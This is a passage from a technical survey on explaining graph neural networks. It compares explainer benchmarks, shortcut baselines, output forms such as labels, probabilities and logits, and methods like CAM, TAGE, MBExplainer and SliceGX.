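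An older benchmark, *BAGEL* (Rathee, Anand and colleagues, 2022), gives a different order. It kept the features that an explanation marks as important, replaced the rest with random values from the dataset, and counted how often the prediction stayed the same. For a GCN on Cora, PGM-Explainer scored 0.84, GNNExplainer 0.71 and Integrated Gradients 0.45. Plain gradients scored 0.15, no better than an empty explanation. But the test multiplies each feature by its importance score, so an explainer that gives every feature a low score keeps almost nothing, even if it ranks the features correctly.

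In another test, Rathee and colleagues connected each misclassified node to ten training nodes of its true class and retrained the GNN. On Cora, the GCN then classified 79 of the 88 nodes correctly, which suggests that it used the new edges. With explanations of 20 nodes, GNNExplainer found 84% of the added neighbours, plain gradients 46% and PGM-Explainer 22%. Zorro, which like PGM-Explainer only queries the model, found 80%, but with 45 nodes per explanation.

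No family of explainers does best on all these tests. Gradients may help more with locating a pattern than with avoiding false alarms, and the choice of measure can matter as much as the level of access to the model.

### High scores without the model

The adjacency-matrix baseline of Pereira and colleagues, which never queries the GNN, scores the importance of node $j$ for node $i$'s prediction as

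$$\text{score}(j)=(\tilde A^3)_{ij}$$

where $\tilde A$ is the normalised adjacency matrix from the GCN formula. The table compares the accuracy of this baseline with that of the best of five explainers for a GCN.

| | Baseline, % | Best explainer, % |
|---|---|---|
| Houses | 99.9 | 99.6 (FastDnX) |
| Houses in two communities | 98.1 | 95.4 (FastDnX) |
| Grids | 99.9 | 93.9 (FastDnX) |
| Bottles | 99.9 | 99.8 (FastDnX) |
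| Cycles on a tree | 95.9 | 94.1 (PGM-Explainer) |
| Grids on a tree | 90.4 | 86.8 (PGM-Explainer) |

The baseline works because motif nodes usually have fewer edges than the base nodes around them. The score adds up all three-step routes between two nodes, dividing each step by the square root of the product of the degrees of the nodes it connects. If a target has a degree of 4, counting its edge to itself, a step to a motif node with a degree of 3 has a weight of $1/\sqrt{12}$, or about 0.29, while a step to a base node with a degree of 21 has a weight of about 0.11. The routes inside the motif therefore get the highest scores.

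The baseline probably still wins on the two tree datasets, where the degrees overlap more, because the tests cover only targets inside a motif, and many of the nodes nearest to such a target belong to the same motif. In a six-node cycle, for example, all the other nodes are within three steps of the target.

The ground truth can also be wrong for a particular model. *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, 2021) raised this problem, and *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises its argument. Suppose motif A marks one class and motif B marks the other. A GNN can learn to detect only motif B and use a bias term to predict the other class by default. An explainer should then not report motif A, but the benchmark would count the omission as an error. A poorly trained GNN causes a similar problem, because the explainer is penalised for omitting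 evidence that the model never learned to use.

Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues (2021), in *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, found such a mismatch in the house dataset. For nodes at the "shoulder" of a house, the triangle or the square alone was enough for a GCN to predict correctly, so the full house was larger than necessary. They suggest testing several motifs on the trained GNN and using the most compact sufficient motif as the ground truth.

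ROC-AUC can be misleadingly high when most edges lie outside the motif. For shoulder nodes, GNNExplainer had a ROC-AUC of 0.98, but the area under its precision–recall curve, which is more sensitive to false positives, was only 0.51.

Faber and colleagues proposed new datasets in which the GNN needs the intended evidence to get the answer right. The coloured-neighbour and infected-node tests used by He and Mishne are versions of two of these datasets. The datasets make it more likely that the ground truth matches the evidence the model uses, but they don't rule out shortcuts for the explainer. Pereira and colleagues found that ranking nodes by $\tilde A^2$ was 93.0% accurate on one of the datasets and 99.6% on another, compared with 94.0% and 99.5% for FastDnX.

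B-XAIC checks more directly whether the model uses the intended evidence. When Proszewska and colleagues replaced the pattern's atoms with carbon, the GIN's F1 score fell from 99.8% to 0% for boron and from 99.3% to 8.6% for indoles. For the screening patterns, it fell only from 94.0% to 39.6%, so the ground truth is less certain for them. Nerini and colleagues avoid this problem by not using ground truth. A ranking based on the adjacency matrix could still do well on their measures, but only if the GNN's output depended on the top-ranked edges.

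B-XAIC has no fixed target node, so closeness to a target can't be used to find the answer, but other shortcuts may remain. For example, ranking atoms by how rare their element is would probably find most boron atoms without running the GNN, and the benchmark includes no baseline of this kind. Its molecules without the pattern partly guard against this shortcut, because the ranking would often single out a chlorine or sulphur atom in a molecule that contains no boron.

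## What the final-layer output reveals and what it hides

Most of the comparisons so far treat the output as one number, the probability $v$ of the predicted class. A model may instead return only a label, or it may return logits or embeddings. The same perturbation can look important in one form of output and irrelevant in another.

### Labels, probabilities and saturation

The table shows the either-part example in three forms. The log-odds are $\ln\frac{v}{1-v}$, which equals the difference between the two logits in a two-class model.

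| | Label | Probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full graph | original | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| Without A | original | 0.85 | 1.73 |
| Without A and B | changed | 0.10 | −2.20 |

With labels only, removing A or B alone has no visible effect, so an explainer has to remove both at once. Labels also hide how close a prediction came to changing. A fall in probability from 0.90 to 0.51 leaves the label unchanged, while a much smaller fall from 0.51 to 0.49 changes it. Random perturbations can recover some of this detail, because the share of noisy graphs that keep the original label is a graded score. Zorro uses this method, but each score takes many queries, and with 100 queries the score's standard error can be as high as 0.05.

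Probabilities show small effects, but near 0 and 1 they change little even when the logits change a lot. If the other class's logit stays at 0, a fall in the predicted class's logit from 6 to 4 lowers its probability by only 0.016, while a fall from 1 to −1 lowers it by 0.46. An explainer that uses probabilities may therefore give tiny scores to every input that contributes to a very confident prediction.

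Researchers call this flattening saturation. An outsider can undo it by converting the probabilities to log-odds, as for GraphSHAP-IQ, unless the interface rounds them too much. At two decimal places, a probability of 0.9975 becomes 1.00, which has no finite log-odds. Log-odds can also exaggerate small changes near certainty. A fall from 0.9999 to 0.999 counts as much as a fall from 0.60 to 0.13, although only the second changes the label.

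Saturation can also happen inside the model, where changing the form of the output doesn't help. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) describes a small network whose output stops rising once its two inputs add up to 1. When both inputs are 1, setting either one to 0 doesn't change the output, and the gradients are zero too. The either-part example is a milder case, since removing A lowers the log-odds by 0.46 but removing both A and B lowers them by 4.39.

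### Why a single logit can mislead

Logits don't flatten as probabilities do, but they have a different problem. Adding the same number $t$ to every logit changes no probability:

$$\frac{e^{z_c+t}}{\sum_k e^{z_k+t}}=\frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The number $t$ can even depend on the input. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, conclude that a single logit is meaningless by itself. Suppose a model gives these outputs for two classes:

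| | Logit of predicted class | Logit of other class | Margin | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full graph | 5.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.98 |
| Without A | 3.0 | −1.0 | 4.0 | 0.98 |
| Without B | 4.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.82 |

By the predicted class's logit, A matters four times as much as B. By the margin between the classes, A doesn't matter at all, and the probability agrees with the margin. For any number of classes, Di Mauro and colleagues define the margin as

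$$z_c-\ln\sum_{k\ne c}e^{z_k}=\ln\frac{p_c}{1-p_c}$$

The right-hand side follows from the softmax formula and shows that the margin equals the log-odds, so the margin avoids both the flattening and the arbitrary shift. In practice, some of Di Mauro and colleagues' verdicts changed depending on which output they measured.

In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) showed that shifting a model's logits can badly distort an explanation. They modified an image classifier to add the same number to all its logits, and made that number depend only on activity in the upper left corner of the last pooling layer. The probabilities stayed the same, as did the Grad-CAM heatmaps based on them. Heatmaps based on the logits highlighted that corner whether the picture showed a football, a maze or a dog.

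The test used gradients, but an explainer that queries the model and reads one logit would have the same problem. Further training wouldn't remove the shift, because the shift doesn't affect the training loss. A supplier could therefore make a model's logits misleading without changing any of its predictions.

Srinivas and Fleuret recommend judging perturbations by the change in probability or accuracy instead of the change in a logit. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that many papers don't make clear which output they explain, and that the choice of output matters less as the number of classes grows.

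### One query, many predictions

A query to a node classifier returns class scores for every node, or 18,956 numbers on Cora. PGM-Explainer, GraphLIME and DnX all use the predictions for nodes other than the one being explained.

These extra predictions can also reveal the minimum number of message-passing layers in the model. If an auditor changes one node's features and predictions change up to three steps away, the model must have at least three such layers. It could have more, because a layer can pass each node's vector on unchanged.

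### Last-layer embeddings

Last-layer node embeddings contain everything the final prediction depends on, and often more, because the classifier may ignore some differences between embeddings. A node classifier typically applies the same small network to each node's embedding separately (Longa, Azzolin and colleagues, 2024, *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*).

CAM (class activation mapping) scores each node by multiplying its embedding $e_i$ by the classifier's weights $w^c$. In a graph with $n$ nodes, the average of these scores plus the classifier's bias $b_c$ is the logit of class $c$:

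$$z_c=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (w^c)^\top e_i+b_c$$

Each node's term is its share of the logit. The division is exact, but it applies to the embeddings, not to the inputs. Take the row of nodes 1–2–3 again, in which only node 1 has a non-zero feature. With two GCN layers, all weights equal to 1 and no bias, the results are:

| Node | Embedding | Share of the logit by CAM | Fall in the logit if the node's feature becomes 0 |
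|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.417 | 45% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.340 | 37% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.167 | 18% | 0% |

In this example, CAM gives more than half of the credit to nodes whose own features contribute nothing. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) notes that image researchers usually apply such maps to the last convolutional layer because they expect it to best balance meaning and location. Here, two layers already blur the location.

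CAM needs only one pass through the model, but it isn't an output-only method because it reads embeddings and classifier weights. If a model also returned its embeddings, an outsider could work out the weights that separate two classes. The difference between the classes' logits is a linear function of the average embedding, so about 65 suitable graphs would be enough for 64-dimensional embeddings.

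#### TAGE: explaining embeddings before the task is known

Companies often train one GNN to produce embeddings and then train many small models on top of it. *Task-Agnostic Graph Explanations* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2022) introduces TAGE, a single explainer designed to serve all of these models. During training, TAGE receives random vectors that mark some embedding dimensions as important. It learns to select edges that preserve the embedding in those dimensions. To explain a particular prediction, it replaces the random vector with the gradient of the small model's output, which shows the dimensions that model relies on.

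The main gain is time. Xie and colleagues estimate that explaining all 121 prediction tasks for a protein network would take 0.83 days with TAGE, 10.7 days with PGExplainer and 28 days with GNNExplainer. TAGE also had a higher average Fid+ than PGExplainer on all 12 tasks they compared, even though they trained a separate PGExplainer for each task. However, the scores varied widely between individual predictions.

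Xie and colleagues think TAGE does better because different embeddings can produce similar predictions. Requiring a subgraph to preserve the embedding is stricter than requiring only the same prediction, so it gives the explainer more to learn from. But TAGE needs both the embeddings and the downstream model's gradients, and its training also appears to need gradients through the GNN.

#### MBExplainer: when another model uses the embeddings

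*MBEXPLAINER* (Golgoon, Franks and colleagues, 2024) explains systems in which a second model combines a GNN's embeddings with ordinary tabular data. For example, a lender might feed a customer's embedding and income into a set of decision trees. Explaining only the trees could show that embedding dimension 17 was important, which would mean nothing to the customer.

MBExplainer instead returns a subgraph, a set of node features and a set of table features. It runs a tree search like SubgraphX's for each component and scores candidates by Shapley values. A separate algorithm learns which search to continue next. Each query runs the GNN on a reduced graph, then passes the resulting embedding and a partly masked table to the second model.

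MBExplainer needs no gradients, which decision trees wouldn't provide anyway. However, it takes the two trained models as separate inputs because it has to combine a reduced graph with table values from the original. An interface that calculates the table from the submitted graph wouldn't allow this. If the interface accepted the graph and the table separately, MBExplainer could work from queries alone.

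The method is slow. One explanation took 14 minutes on MUTAG, 42 on a set of drug-like molecules and up to 350 on a citation network. SubgraphX took 7 and 4 minutes on the two molecular datasets, but it explained only the GNN. The published tests include example explanations but no fidelity scores, so it is hard to judge whether the extra time produces better explanations.

### Equal outputs, equal explanations

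If two networks return the same output for every input, any deterministic method that only queries them must give them the same explanation, whatever form the output takes. The method chooses its first query before it has learned anything about the network, so that query is the same for both. Each later query depends only on the outputs so far, which are also the same, so the two runs never differ. A random method also gives both networks the same explanation if both runs use the same random numbers.

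The two networks may still work differently. Let $a$ be 1 if part A is present and 0 otherwise, and let $b$ be the same for B. Consider the networks

$$P=a+\text{ReLU}(b-a),\qquad Q=b+\text{ReLU}(a-b)$$

P and Q both return 1 if a graph contains part A, part B or both, and 0 if it contains neither. But P takes A as a direct input and uses its ReLU unit only when A is missing, while Q takes B directly and uses its unit only when B is missing. If a fault fixed that unit at 0, P would wrongly return 0 for graphs that contain only B, and Q would do so for graphs that contain only A.

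Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, argue that an explainer should give the same scores to any two networks with equal outputs, an axiom they call implementation invariance. They reason that training may arrive at either network by chance, and that this shouldn't affect the credit for an output. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that SHAP satisfies the axiom but DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation don't. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) objects on similar grounds to a method that looks for interactions in a network's first layer, because networks with the same outputs can have very different first layers.

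Gradients with respect to the inputs usually satisfy the axiom too, so access to them doesn't remove the limit. They can violate it at corners in the function. With $a=b=1$, software that sets the gradient of ReLU at 0 to 0 would give all the credit to A in P and all of it to B in Q. This difference comes only from how the networks are written, so it would mislead anyone who wanted to know which part matters. GNNs have another exception, because two models can agree on every ordinary graph but give different outputs on the fractional edges that GNNExplainer uses.

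Queries can reveal more than gradients. *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (Dejl, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a unit that estimates heart attack risk as $\text{ReLU}(0.9x_1-x_2)$. Chest pain ($x_1=1$) raises the estimate, but pain that gets worse with breathing ($x_2=1$) cancels it. With both present, the output and both gradients are 0. A query without $x_2$ returns 0.9, which exposes the conflict. But if two signals inside a network cancel for every input, no query can detect them.

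### What SliceGX finds between the layers

An output-only explainer also can't determine at which layer a piece of evidence affected the prediction. Distance sets a lower bound, because information from three steps away can't reach the target node before the third layer. But a neighbour's features can influence the target in the first layer, a later one, or several.

*SliceGX* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cuts the GNN after a chosen layer and connects the original final classifier to the embeddings there, which gives a label for each layer. It then looks for a connected subgraph that accounts for the label. It favours nodes that strongly influence others, as measured by derivatives of the embeddings, and nodes whose embeddings differ from those around them. It accepts a subgraph if keeping it preserves the label or removing it changes the label, in both the cut model and the full one.

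In one test, a three-layer GCN classified a fraudulent review as benign. The models cut after layers 1 and 2 gave the correct label, so the error appeared only at layer 3. Comparing the explanations for layers 2 and 3 pointed to a benign review three steps away as the likely cause. Yu and colleagues suggest retraining layer 3 or using only two layers, but they didn't test either repair in the case study.

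A query-only explainer could have found the same distant review by removing it and checking whether the label changed, but it couldn't have found that the label was correct after layer 2. Deleting everything more than two steps away isn't equivalent to stopping after layer 2, because the remaining graph still goes through all three layers.

The labels at earlier layers need some caution. The final classifier was trained on layer-3 embeddings, so its label for a layer-2 embedding may not reflect what the model had computed by then. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a cut model can be inconsistent with the original, so they accept an explanation only if both models give the same label for the original graph. In the fraud case, the labels differ at layers 1 and 2, so this condition can't be met there.

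Yu and colleagues also compared SliceGX with other explainers on the final layer, using 100 nodes per dataset. The table shows two of the six datasets, Cora and YelpChi, which is a network of 45,954 reviews. FlowX, one of the competing methods, scores the messages that pass from layer to layer.

| | Cora: Fid+ | Cora: Fid− | YelpChi: Fid+ | YelpChi: Fid− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.11 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
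| PGExplainer | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| SubgraphX | 0.47 | 0.10 | over 24 hours | over 24 hours |
| FlowX | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| SliceGX | 0.71 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.13 |

SliceGX leads on both scores, but its explanations could be very large. They could include up to 5% of the dataset's nodes, which is 135 on Cora and almost 2,300 on YelpChi, plus the nodes that connect them. SliceGX also needs the original model's embeddings, their derivatives and the ability to run the model's layers separately, although Yu and colleagues say the model can be treated as a black box.

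### Is behaviour all a user needs?

How much this matters to a user depends on what she wants the explanation for, even if she is affected only by what the model does.

The model's outputs are mostly enough for contesting a decision. Alice, the loan applicant who needed one more connection, wants to know what would have changed the answer. Two models that give the same output for every input would reject her in the same circumstances, so giving her different reasons would be hard to justify. Golgoon and colleagues, who work at a financial company, note that lenders using graph embeddings for credit decisions need explanations to generate reason codes for adverse decisions. Outputs can supply these reasons if the interface allows the relevant changes to the input. They are less useful if Alice suspects that the model infers her ethnicity from her contacts. Queries can show that different contacts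 would change the decision, but not whether the model represents ethnicity internally.

When debugging, queries can find inputs that cause an error and often the part of the graph responsible, which may be enough if the remedy is better training data. But repairing the network itself requires knowing where in the network the error arises. Some faults would require different repairs in P and Q, even if the two had behaved identically beforehand. An outside auditor usually can't make such repairs, so the missing information matters more to the developer, who can inspect the network directly.

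The reply is correct in principle about predicting behaviour on new graphs, since models that give the same output on every graph will agree on new ones. But no explainer can query every graph. Suppose a model follows the either-part rule unless the graph contains part D, in which case it always predicts the other class. An explainer that only removes parts from a graph without D will never discover the exception. Someone who can inspect the model's units might notice one that responds to D, though it could be hard to find among thousands.

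Internal activity might also help show when a new input is unusual. Dejl and colleagues found that the strength of conflicts inside networks varied with the type of distribution shift. They call this an early result, and tested it on tables and images, not graphs. An auditor without internal access can query graphs that resemble the expected new cases, including ones with added parts, and check whether the explanation still predicts the network's outputs.
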